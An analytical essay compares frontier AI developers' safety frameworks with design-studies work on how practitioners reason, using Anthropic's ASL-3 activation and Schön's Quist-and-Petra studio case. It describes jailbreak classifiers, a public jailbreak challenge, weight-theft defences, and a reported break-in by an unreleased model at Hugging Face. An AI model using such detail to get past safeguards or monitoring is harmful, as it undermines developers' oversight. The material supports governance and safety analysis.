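# Do AI developers' safety frameworks describe how they actually decide? A comparison with design studies of practitioner reasoning

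## Safety frameworks, design studies and the evidence available

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since September 2023, a growing number have published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing the most severe risks from those models, such as help with building biological weapons or carrying out large cyberattacks. Developers state in these frameworks which test results should trigger which safeguards and who has to approve a release. People inside the companies may or may not actually make decisions that way.

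Whether a framework describes how a developer actually decides matters because outsiders cannot watch the decisions and so judge the developer largely by the document. Governments have also begun to base laws on these frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" one, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research organisation for AI governance, traces that law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act partly to the companies' voluntary frameworks. If a developer's conduct differs from its framework, a regulator who checks the framework is not checking how the developer decides.

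A release decision is the choice whether to make a model available outside the company, to whom, and with what safeguards. Anthropic made one in November 2026, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A training decision is the choice whether to start, continue, change or stop the process that produces the model. It comes earlier and is harder to see. In August 2026 OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Between training and release, the developer's own staff and systems usually use the model, a stage called internal deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from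 November 2026, has separate measures for each stage: sealed-off test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse at scale after release.

### What a framework contains

In December 2025, METR found twelve companies with published frameworks and identified nine common elements. These can be summarized as thresholds, evaluations, safeguards, approval and revision.

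A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two levels, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model reaches High if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle for a dangerous agent without a human. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying a model that reaches High, and also during development if the model reaches Critical, whether or not it plans to release it. Google DeepMind sets its thresholds by identifying foreseeable routes to severe harm, then working out the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow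 them.

Some thresholds are quantitative. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP, 2026) sets a threshold for automated research that is met in either of two cases. The first is that the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is that AI progress has doubled in speed, with two years of progress in one, and automation is a plausible cause. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective scale grows ninefold. A doubled year would then multiply it by about 81 (nine times nine), not 18.

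Evaluations test whether a model is near a threshold. They work only if testers draw out everything the model can do, since a test that misses some capabilities can make a dangerous model look safe. Seven of the twelve companies addressed the need to draw out full capabilities in their frameworks, and nine said when or how often they would test.

There are two broad kinds of safeguard. One protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without restrictions. The other limits what users can do with a deployed model, for instance by filtering dangerous requests. A developer makes an if-then commitment when it promises to have specified safeguards ready before work passes a threshold. The point where work must wait is called a gate. METR counted nine frameworks with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions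 for halting development.

That count included Anthropic because of version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since replaced. In version 3.4, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It does promise to delay development and deployment in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a highly capable model (which it defines as one past the automated-research threshold) and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. The RSP is therefore no longer a set of unconditional requirements, as an older version was.

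### Who decides, on paper

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on 2 December. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, assessing the overall risk from its models. Internal experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. It then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on the deployment or development plans that depend on it. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, learn of the decision afterwards.

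The one important exception is that both the board and the trust must approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the risk anyway. Risk reports are issued on their own schedule, not with each new model, so a report and a particular release can be approved separately. For the release, the officer's duties include approving "relevant model development or deployment decisions".

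OpenAI works under version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the document, but it was still applying it in September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews and approves the descriptions of how each kind of harm could come about and advises on safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on release, and the board's Safety and Security Committee has oversight. Under version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the version METR covered, corporate governance bodies judge whether the case for a model's safety is good enough, and no single named officer makes the final decision.

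Companies may also keep a second document to meet legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, while calling the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. Anthropic handles its legal duties under Senate Bill 53 in a separate compliance framework. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin objected that this framework is weaker than the RSP and does not bind the company to anything on internal deployment. According to the summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended it as necessary for flexibility. Whether or not the compliance framework is weaker, a regulator enforcing the legal document is not necessarily enforcing the one the company presents as its practice.

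### Design studies

Design studies is a field of research on how designers, architects and engineers work. In the 1960s, some theorists hoped to make design systematic by having designers analyse the problem, generate solutions, evaluate them and then choose one. Later researchers studied what practitioners actually did by sitting in on architects' studios, asking engineers to think aloud while they solved a problem, and interviewing practitioners about finished projects.

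Donald Schön argued in *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983) that skilled professionals rethink a problem while working on it, which he called reflection-in-action. Nigel Cross, a British design researcher, studied what is distinctive about how designers think. Erik Stolterman, who works on the design of interactive technology, has argued that methods devised by academics often suit design practice badly. Their work is about studios and offices, so it may not apply to a company deciding whether to release an AI model. A developer that departs from its published framework may well have broken a promise, which is usually not true of an architect who departs from the textbook method.

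Schön had earlier developed a distinction with the organisational theorist Chris Argyris that carries over more easily. In *Theory in Practice* (1974), they distinguished people's espoused theory, the principles they give when asked how they would act, from their theory-in-use, the principles that would predict what they do. An observer has to infer the theory-in-use from conduct, because people often cannot state it themselves and may sincerely believe it matches their espoused theory. A mismatch is therefore not proof of bad faith. By analogy, a safety framework is a company's espoused theory, and the company's theory-in-use can be inferred only from its decisions.

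A framework, like any process model (a stated sequence of steps for a kind of work), can describe how people do the work, prescribe how they ought to do it, or record afterwards what they did. A description is false if people don't work that way, but a prescription isn't true or false, and it can be a good rule even if people break it. A record can be accurate about the evidence and the outcome and still make the process that led from one to the other look more direct than it was.

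The RSP serves all three purposes. In the introduction, Anthropic presents the policy as establishing "how we make decisions about AI development and deployment", which reads as description. The many sentences beginning "we will" are prescriptions, and the risk reports, which are meant to reflect the company's reasoning, are records. Senate Bill 53 also combines description and prescription, since it requires the developer to describe its approach and comply with it. A critic who claims that a framework "does not match reality" therefore has to specify whether the company misdescribed its process, broke its own rule or tidied up the account later.

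### The views to be tested

There are four main views of how frameworks relate to practice.

- Gates steer decisions. Developers hold models back or add safeguards because a threshold required it. The record should then contain releases that slipped or changed because of a test result, at some commercial cost.
- The framework is one resource for skilled judgement. Staff use it alongside surprising results, outside advice and their own sense of the model, so two similar test results might lead to different decisions.
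- The framework is a useful reconstruction. The deliberation is messier than the document, and the company afterwards sets out its reasons in the order the framework calls for. Outsiders still gain something, because they can check the reasons.
- The framework is an image of control. The company adopts it to reassure regulators and the public while daily work goes on much as before, a pattern that organisation theorists call decoupling.

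Each of these views can be right about some companies, or about some decisions at one company. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which view applies, because a developer that pauses a release may be following its threshold, or may be reacting to a shock and citing the threshold afterwards.

Another position is that rules fixed in advance should bind judgement whatever the practice is, and that evidence of experts departing from the rules is a reason to tighten them. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, complained along these lines that the sections on safeguards generally leave open how much assurance the company must have, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing in a personal capacity about his employer Anthropic, expected the company's move away from "binding ourselves to the mast" to upset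 some people. He also pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. A study of how developers decide cannot settle whether rules should bind their judgement, but it can show what a binding rule would have changed.

### What evidence there is

Most of the evidence comes from the developers themselves, in frameworks, risk reports and the system cards that accompany releases and describe a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Some of it is detailed, such as Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which has a section on the review that precedes internal deployment and includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the risk assessment. Developers have also published unflattering evidence, which is more believable for that reason. In October 2024 Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of its first policy, including finishing a round of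 tests three days late, according to an earlier copy of its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). In the August 2026 report it disclosed a larger failure, according to Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026): filters meant to catch bioweapon requests had been off during 133 million exchanges with contractors.

Even so, a company can disclose only what it has noticed, and it chooses how to describe that. Anthropic's own experts draft its risk reports, and the company grades its own progress towards the goals in its published safety roadmap. It commissions an outside review about once a year, but the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the required people approved a decision without assessing whether it was sound.

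Insiders report things that no official document contains, but they have their own stakes. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the company's oversight bodies. They maintain that they kept to "the working norms of the time" and that colleagues can no longer tell what is allowed. A framework cannot supply this kind of testimony about theory-in-use. However, the testimony comes from one side of an employment dispute, and it concerns open disagreement and work with outside experts more than any particular release. Accounts by current executives and staff have the opposite slant.

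Press reports add some evidence but leave questions about what OpenAI did and why. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Constantin's article on the rewriting of the Preparedness Framework attributes the rewrite to OpenAI's finding that its Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cyberattacks, and to a break-in by an unreleased model at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company stressed that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to that incident. Both accounts may be partly true. The four views differ over why a company acted, and this is the question on which the public record offers the least evidence.

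The best evidence would come from someone present when the decisions are made, as it did in the design studies. OpenAI took a step towards this in November 2026 with a pilot that places assessors from four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes their task as evaluating model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. An assessor could do this without hearing how executives weigh the results before a release. The access also appears much narrower than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

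Anthropic publishes the most, including every past version of its policy, some with marked-up changes, so it is overrepresented in any comparison of this kind. This skews the comparison both for and against the company, because readers get its own account of its reasoning and its lapses, while a rival that disclosed less could have had the same lapses without outsiders knowing. Much less is public about Google DeepMind's actual decisions, so the lack of reported departures from its framework is weak evidence that there were none.

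## The case that staged gates steer what developers do

METR, an outside organization then called ARC Evals, developed the idea behind Anthropic's policy in 2023 with help from several people, including Karnofsky, who had not yet joined Anthropic. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) makes the original argument that a developer should state in advance what level of ability it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions continuing to deploy or scale up its models would be too dangerous. Karnofsky (2024) described this as an if-then commitment that includes delaying deployment if necessary.

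METR expected this to work mainly because a developer with such a policy has to make its safeguards work if it wants to keep building more capable models, which gives the people who want the next model a reason to want the safeguards too. To write the policy, the company also has to work out which abilities its current protections could not handle, what it would need to improve, and which tests matter most, none of which is necessary for publishing a general statement about caution.

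A conditional promise is also easier to agree on than a pause. People who think AI could be extremely dangerous can support it, and so can people who think it is too early to worry, because each side expects the tests to prove it right. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) argues that companies can adopt such commitments without agreeing on whether major risks are imminent. In remarks for the UK AI Safety Summit, Anthropic also argued for them on the grounds that new abilities arrive unpredictably. It compared AI development to a car industry in which each new model had some chance of developing a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost. A manufacturer would then need regular tests and a response worked out beforehand.

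In METR's bioweapons example, a developer whose model could guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols would have to stop users from getting that help and stop thieves from taking the weights. If it could not keep users from getting the help, it would have to withhold the model even from its own staff. If it could not prevent theft, it would have to secure the weights as well as it could and build no more models with such abilities until its security improved.

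METR expected voluntary commitments to fall short without regulation, and it was not sure anyone could build tests that catch early warning signs without constant false alarms. It also suggested an exception that would let a developer continue if its rivals were rushing ahead, as long as it told its employees, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe.

The people behind staged gates disagreed about how important it was for developers to stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, called the promise to pause scaling or delay deployment perhaps the most notable part of the policy. Karnofsky wrote in 2026 that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal. The first goal on his list was to make companies work urgently on safeguards, which a gate can do even if it never stops a model.

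### One model under Anthropic's version 2.2

Suppose a developer has trained a model that answers questions about virus experiments better than most specialists and helps novices write much better plans for acquiring a pathogen. Nobody knows whether it would actually help someone make a weapon. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in force from May 2025 until February 2026, set out the next steps in such a case.

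The relevant threshold is CBRN-3, named after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use such weapons, compared with what they could do with the online resources of 2023. Anthropic applies its baseline safeguards, the AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) Standard, to models below the threshold, but must meet ASL-3 for models that reach it, which requires stronger protection against misuse and theft of the weights.

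Staff first check whether the model is notably more capable than the last one they tested in full. It qualifies if automated tests show a gain equal to a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms), or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting have accumulated. If neither is true, testing can stop, although the Responsible Scaling Officer may order a full assessment anyway.

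In the full assessment, staff have to show that the model is unlikely to reach the threshold. They map the ways an attacker could cause harm and test each one. They test versions without safety training, since an attacker might bypass it or steal the weights. They also forecast how much the results could improve before the next round. Ideally the full assessment takes about a month.

Staff then write a Capability Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it justifies keeping the model at ASL-2. If it does, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. If it does not, Anthropic must "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold." This rule would probably apply to the imagined model, because nobody can show that it is safe. The rule is a large part of the case for gates, since it puts a burden on the company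 when a model's safety is in doubt.

Next, staff write a Safeguards Report arguing that the company's protections meet the ASL-3 standards. The deployment standard has seven criteria, including attacks by expert testers and quick repair of any weakness they find. The chief executive and the officer again make the decision. Meanwhile, staff check that the model is well below the next threshold, which concerns help to state weapons programmes. If the protections meet the standards and the model is well below that threshold, Anthropic can release it.

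If the safeguards are not ready, the chief executive and the officer may approve quicker measures that give the same assurance, such as sending biology questions to a weaker model. If those fail too, Anthropic withdraws the model, or deletes the weights if it cannot protect them. It also pauses training of any equally capable model until it meets the security standard. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need these harsher steps. Where the policy is ambiguous, the officer or the chief executive interprets it.

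### The same model under OpenAI's version 2

Under the OpenAI framework, the model goes through similar stages. Staff run automated tests on a version that almost never refuses a request. The biology tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the idea to the release of the agent. Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI chose beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached the High level. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report.

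The group can find that the model has reached High, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts. The scores alone don't determine the finding, because the group also weighs other evidence, including how sound each test was. For the imagined model, it would probably want a deep dive. If that were also inconclusive, no general OpenAI rule would treat the doubt as crossing the threshold, and the group's chair would make any final decision needed. But OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross the threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

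If the finding is High, staff write a Safeguards Report on how harm could occur, how well each safeguard works and what risk remains. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or narrower terms of release. It tries to keep its demands targeted and non-disruptive. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and can accept the remaining risk and act without the group's participation, though the board may reverse the decision. If the model reaches Critical instead, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

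Both companies would respond to the biology results with a written report, a review and a decision by a named person. They differ most in how they treat unclear results. Anthropic must add safeguards if a result is unclear, although the chief executive and the officer decide whether it is. OpenAI runs more tests and, if those do not help, the group and the leadership make a judgement.

### How a public target changes work

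A gate can affect a company long before any model reaches it. When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, it described one purpose of the original policy as "an internal forcing function". The intention was that staff would treat safeguards as requirements for launching and training models, and so make faster progress on them.

Karnofsky, writing the same day, explains how this works. The company publishes a target and ties it to safe development, so that missing it would be embarrassing. Everyone at the company, including people who don't find the risk convincing, then knows that the leadership supports the target. When someone endangers it by acting or failing to act, colleagues object and may take the matter to someone more senior.

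Suppose a product team wants to offer a model on a partner's cloud platform before the safety filters work there. Without a public target, safety staff have to persuade people with a launch date that the filters are worth a delay. With one, they can point out that the launch would break a published standard, and the product team has to defend its plan to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

None of this requires anyone to believe that the company would really stop training models. Karnofsky thought that most of the old policy's force came from this shared knowledge, and that the policy had not made people sacrifice everything else to its goals. He had an interest in that conclusion, because he led the revision that removed the implied promise to pause, but his comparison of ASL-3 with the next level, ASL-4, gives it some support. Both levels carried the same threat of a pause, yet staff worked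 urgently on ASL-3, while work on ASL-4 lacked that focus. People took ASL-4 to mean protecting the weights against state-backed attackers, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in the time available without a pause or something close to it. At ASL-4, the threat mostly pressured staff to judge that models fell short of the threshold.

He concluded that a forcing function works best when the target is ambitious but achievable. His explanation is plausible, but Anthropic had also left ASL-4 largely undefined, so the target may have been unclear as well as out of reach.

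### The activation of ASL-3 in May 2025

The best evidence for the forcing function is Anthropic's first use of ASL-3. When the company released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it judged the model well below the CBRN-3 threshold but noticed that the model's biology results were improving. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it then decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready before they were required, and it expected the first version to need work.

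Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the next model, Claude Opus 4, describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. People with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average. People who could also use Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had decided that a factor of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk and that 2.8 or less would be acceptable.

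Other tests gave mixed results. On two long virology tasks, a score under 50% counted as evidence that the model was below the threshold, and a score over 80% as evidence that it was above. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%. It did better than experts on 17 of 33 questions about bioweapons, far from the 27 that would have caused concern. Specialists from the consultancy Deloitte found substantially more risk in some parts of the process, along with critical errors that would have prevented many people from succeeding.

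Anthropic's Frontier Red Team compiled the results in a report, with all the scores from every model version it had tested, and the company's Alignment Stress Testing team criticised the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then chose ASL-3 for Opus 4. They could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, but they had not found that it had, and later biology studies did not settle the question. Anthropic left open a return to ASL-2 if further testing allowed it. It released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2 at the same time.

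The main new protection against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate language models that scan users' requests and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of content. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic described prohibited, borderline and clearly harmless uses, generated examples of each and trained the classifiers to tell them apart. The company was most worried about universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that get past a model's refusals on one question after another. It also set up slower monitoring that could use stronger models, offered up to $26,000 for reports of such jailbreaks, and let vetted users apply for exemptions.

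Anthropic began limiting how much data could leave the systems that held the weights. Weights are very large files, so a low limit makes stealing them slow. If they filled one terabyte and outgoing traffic could not exceed ten megabytes a second, copying them would take more than a day, and security staff might notice in that time. The limits were still preliminary in May 2025. Anyone who needed access to the weights also had to get a second person's approval. Anthropic counted more than 100 new controls in all. It said that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, just inside the 5 to 10% that its standard called for. But it had narrowed that standard the same month, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

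### How well the classifiers worked

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives results from a public challenge in which people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons past an earlier set of classifiers. Of the 339 who succeeded on the first question, only four got through all eight, and they took about 50 hours on average. On seven of the eight questions, the successful answers contained fewer of the expected details than an unguarded model's answers did, probably in part because people moved on as soon as an answer passed.

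The classifiers that Anthropic was preparing for release blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 disguised requests, all based on 25 harmful biology questions. On a collection of attacks from outside testers they scored 98.3%, compared with 93.1% for an older system in which thousands of hours of attempts had produced no universal jailbreak. Anthropic also tested how quickly it could repair a weakness, and found that training on variations of known attacks reduced the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. The training also caused more false alarms, raising the share of questions wrongly blocked in one biology set from 17.9% to 21.5%.

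These results are impressive, but the hardest test, the public challenge, used a different system from the one Anthropic released. Participants attacked chemistry classifiers, while the released classifiers covered biology, were smaller and were allowed to block fewer harmless requests. Anthropic acknowledged that these differences might make the released system less robust.

Anthropic also had to interpret its policy's standard that safeguards should make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. It took this to mean putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, and it rejected stricter readings as disproportionate. It expected an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Anthropic was setting the threshold it had to meet, and someone else reading the same policy might have set a higher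 one.

### What the policy changed inside the company

A few researchers can build a classifier, but a company needs many more people to run one on its main products. Karnofsky, who advised the Responsible Scaling Officer at the time, lists what this took. Engineers had to build the classifiers into production systems, keep them fast and cheap, and update them as those systems changed. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and decide on requests for exemptions. Staff who worked with outside platforms had to make sure those platforms ran the same classifiers. Many of the people involved had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous. The officer met regularly with people from many departments to coordinate the work.

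Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to jailbreak without something very much like the RSP. He thinks some people would have made this a priority and others would not, and that the result would have been weak because so many things have to go right. He also says that researchers began working on the classifiers largely because of pressure from the policy.

Anthropic wrote the Safeguards Report to explain to its board and the public why it believed it met the standard, and to do so staff had to gather information from many parts of the company. Karnofsky thinks this gave them a much better idea of where their weaknesses were. Later, when someone proposed a new exemption or a change to the classifiers, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain it in the next update. Staff could still make the change, but not easily without giving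 a reason. Anthropic found the exercise useful enough to make it a regular practice, in the form of version 3.0's risk reports.

This did not ensure that the classifiers were always running. The Safeguards Report had considered that they might go down, and Anthropic expected such outages to be rare. Anthropic later disclosed that the classifiers had been off during 133 million exchanges with contractors.

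Karnofsky is also unsure that making models very hard to jailbreak on a few topics deserved so much of the company's energy, and he asks whether moderate protection on a wider range of topics would have been better. On security, he considers the limits on outbound data a reasonable bet, but he worries that the focus on protecting model weights drew attention away from the many small, "unsexy" improvements that protect a company against all kinds of attack.

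The policy concentrated people's effort, but staff disagreed about what ASL-3 security required. Some thought it meant stopping skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time they had. Others thought such insiders were outside its scope, and he believes Anthropic would probably have met that lower standard without limiting outbound data at all.

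### From redirected work to a description of decisions

The ASL-3 case is hard to reconcile with the view that frameworks only create an appearance of control, at least for this company and this threshold. Anthropic accepted higher computing costs, some frustrated customers and a large programme of security work, when it could have done much less if it had only wanted to appear safe.

It is harder to know how much of this the policy caused. The main account comes from someone who helped design the idea and then worked on it at Anthropic, although he is open about what went wrong. Some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers for bioweapons. Anthropic counts this as a sign of its policy's influence, but developers with capable enough models might have built them anyway.

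Even if the policy did redirect the work, it may not describe how Anthropic made the decision. Under the policy, staff test the model, two executives judge the results, and stronger safeguards follow if the results require them. The Anthropic system card follows that order, saying that testers could not rule out dangerous abilities and that this led to the decision to use ASL-3. In the activation report, Anthropic says it made the decision after the previous model's launch, based on a trend. The two accounts are compatible if the company first decided to prepare the safeguards and later decided to switch them on. But someone who read only the system card would think the tests influenced the decision more than they did.

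An outsider could not have predicted Anthropic's decisions from the numbers either. Opus 4's factor of 2.53 was below the 2.8 that the company had called acceptable, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 64% on the virology tasks, where a score below 50% would have ruled out concern, and Anthropic still released it under ASL-2.

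## Schön, Cross and Stolterman on how practitioners reason

In Schön's account of professional work, it is normal for measurements and established methods to leave a decision open. Schön, who taught urban planning at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote *The Reflective Practitioner* when, as he saw it, the public was losing confidence in engineers, doctors, planners and other professionals. He thought the professions had made this worse by accepting a mistaken description of their knowledge, which he called technical rationality. According to this description, researchers produce scientific theory and technique, professional schools teach them, and practitioners solve problems by applying them.

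Schön's main objection was that a technique is useful only after someone has decided what the problem is. Civil engineers know how to build a road, but deciding which road to build is harder, because geography, money and politics are mixed up and no engineering formula separates them. Once the engineers have somehow decided, they may be able to solve the problem with the techniques they learned. If the finished road then unexpectedly destroys a neighbourhood, they are uncertain again.

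Schön called this earlier work problem setting, in which people choose what to pay attention to and frame the context in which they look at it. Suppose one planner frames a road as a way to move freight and another frames it as a threat to the people living beside it. They will collect different facts and count different results as success. A better traffic model won't settle their disagreement, because they disagree about what it should measure.

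Schön thought technique had its uses. He described a high ground, where practitioners can rely on research, and a swamp below it, where situations are too confused for that. He thought the problems people care about most are usually in the swamp, so professionals who insist on textbook rigour are limited to less important ones. That contrast is probably too sharp, since much important work in medicine and engineering is routine application of research.

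### Knowing-in-action and surprise

Schön's alternative starts from skills that people have but cannot put into words, which he called knowing-in-action. His example in *Designing as reflective conversation with the materials of a design situation* (1992) is a touch typist who can't say offhand where each letter is, but can find the letters by starting to type, even on an imaginary keyboard. He thought that designers also know more than they can say, and that their descriptions of what they know tend to be inaccurate. A researcher who asks skilled people for their rules may therefore get a sincere but wrong answer.

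This kind of skill usually works without anyone thinking about it. Reflection-in-action begins when a usual move produces a surprising result, welcome or unwelcome. The practitioner asks what in the situation or their own approach led to it, and tries something different on the spot. Schön's examples include jazz musicians, who hear where the others are taking a piece and adjust their own playing to fit as they go.

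A practitioner's experiment differs from a laboratory experiment because the practitioner wants to improve the situation as well as understand it. Schön considered a move successful if "you get what you intend, and you like what you get", including the unintended effects.

In a talk in May 1992, Schön described designing as a conversation in which the designer sees a situation, makes a move and then sees the situation again. The situation's "back-talk" is a metaphor for consequences of the move that the designer didn't foresee, such as a wall that turns out to block the light. Schön added that the conversation becomes reflective "at its best", so his account allows for designers who notice the consequences and carry on regardless.

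### Quist and Petra

Schön's best-known example comes from a study of architectural education in the mid-1970s. Roger Simmonds, a doctoral student at MIT, observed a first-year design studio and invented the names Quist, for the teacher, and Petra, for one of the students. The students were designing an elementary school for a sloping site, and Petra had been working on hers for several weeks when she got stuck. Schön analyses her conversation with Quist, which lasted about twenty minutes, in *Design as a Reflective Conversation with the Situation*, a chapter of his 1983 book.

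She had already made one successful move. Her plan had six separate classrooms, which she found "too small in scale to do much with", so she joined them in pairs to make three L-shaped blocks. After drawing the blocks, she saw that they also put neighbouring grades next to each other, which she had wanted for educational reasons, and created a sheltered area she called a home base. She then gave these effects as further reasons for the change, although she hadn't planned them.

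Her other move, fitting the shape of the building to the contours of the slope, had failed because the two didn't match. Quist lays tracing paper over her sketches and starts to draw and talk. He thinks she has set the wrong problem. The slope is too "screwy" to give the building any order, so she should impose her own: "You should begin with a discipline, even if it is arbitrary". She can break it open later. The problem is now how to place a regular geometry, taken from her L-shaped blocks, on irregular ground.

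The ground falls at most 15 feet over the length of the three blocks, so Quist sets them on three levels, about five feet apart. The roof of each block rises about five feet above the ground at the next level up. Quist notices that five feet is the maximum height of a child, and that the spaces there could be nooks. He hadn't set out to make nooks, and he could not have seen any if the step had been much larger or smaller. He likes them, so he counts them in favour of the geometry.

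The nooks open onto larger areas, and the change of level requires retaining walls, which also mark where one level ends and another begins. Quist suggests that a gallery running behind the classrooms could be a kind of garden, a soft area to set off their hard shapes. He places the kindergarten, and its position suggests where the administration should go. He then remarks that the layout "works slightly with the contours". Petra had wanted the building to fit the slope. Quist gave up that requirement at the start, and has now met a much weaker version of it. Schön comments that the fit is not very strong but is enough.

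Quist extends the gallery so that people can look down from it, and finds the result "nice". He loosens the shape of the cafeteria to catch the sun in both summer and winter. When he and Petra stop to look at the plan, he says of the gallery, which she had thought of as a passage, that "in a very minor way, that is the major thing." He also likes the plan because it has an order "that you could explain to someone", so he judges a plan partly by whether the designer can explain it.

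Shortly afterwards Quist rejects Petra's position for the administration offices because it "just ruins the whole idea". That idea did not exist when the conversation began. He found it during the work and is already using it as a standard to rule things out. He then tells Petra to keep drawing and try different grids, and before the review ends he advises her to keep moving back and forth between the single unit and the whole.

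Schön concludes that Quist judges each move by whether its consequences are desirable, whether it respects what earlier moves require, and what new problems or possibilities it creates. Schön finds "a literal logic of design" in the conversation, a pattern of if-then statements such as that a road in one place requires a turning circle in another. A designer must generally respect these implications and may break them only knowingly. But the implications arise from choices the designer makes during the work, such as where to put the road, so the designer could not have written them all down beforehand.

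The standards are partly personal, but designers can't choose whether a design will meet them. Schön and Wiggins (1992), in *Kinds of Seeing in Designing*, point out that another architect might have been content with Petra's six small classrooms. But once Petra had judged them too small, she could still have drawn the L shapes and found them no better. In a design game that Schön describes in his 1992 paper, a student named Rex built a cross out of construction-kit bricks and decided to connect its six ends. He chose that goal himself, but he had no parts of the right length, so he ended up joining short and long flexible tubes.

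### What the finished account leaves out

At the end of the semester, the students in Quist's studio had to present their designs to him and a jury of outside critics. A student presenting the school that Quist sketched could begin with the gallery and explain the rest of the building in relation to it. This would be a fair account of the building but a poor account of how it was designed. The gallery became important late in the process and partly by accident, which the critics could not tell from the drawings.

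Schön calls this kind of mistake "historical revisionism", meaning that people read into the beginning of a process something that emerged only at its end. His example is a student trying to find the area of a parallelogram for the first time. She may eventually see that she can cut a triangle off one end and move it to the other to make a rectangle, then multiply the base by the height. Anyone who now describes her task as rearranging triangles is using terms she did not have at the start, when she still had to do the hard part of seeing the triangles.

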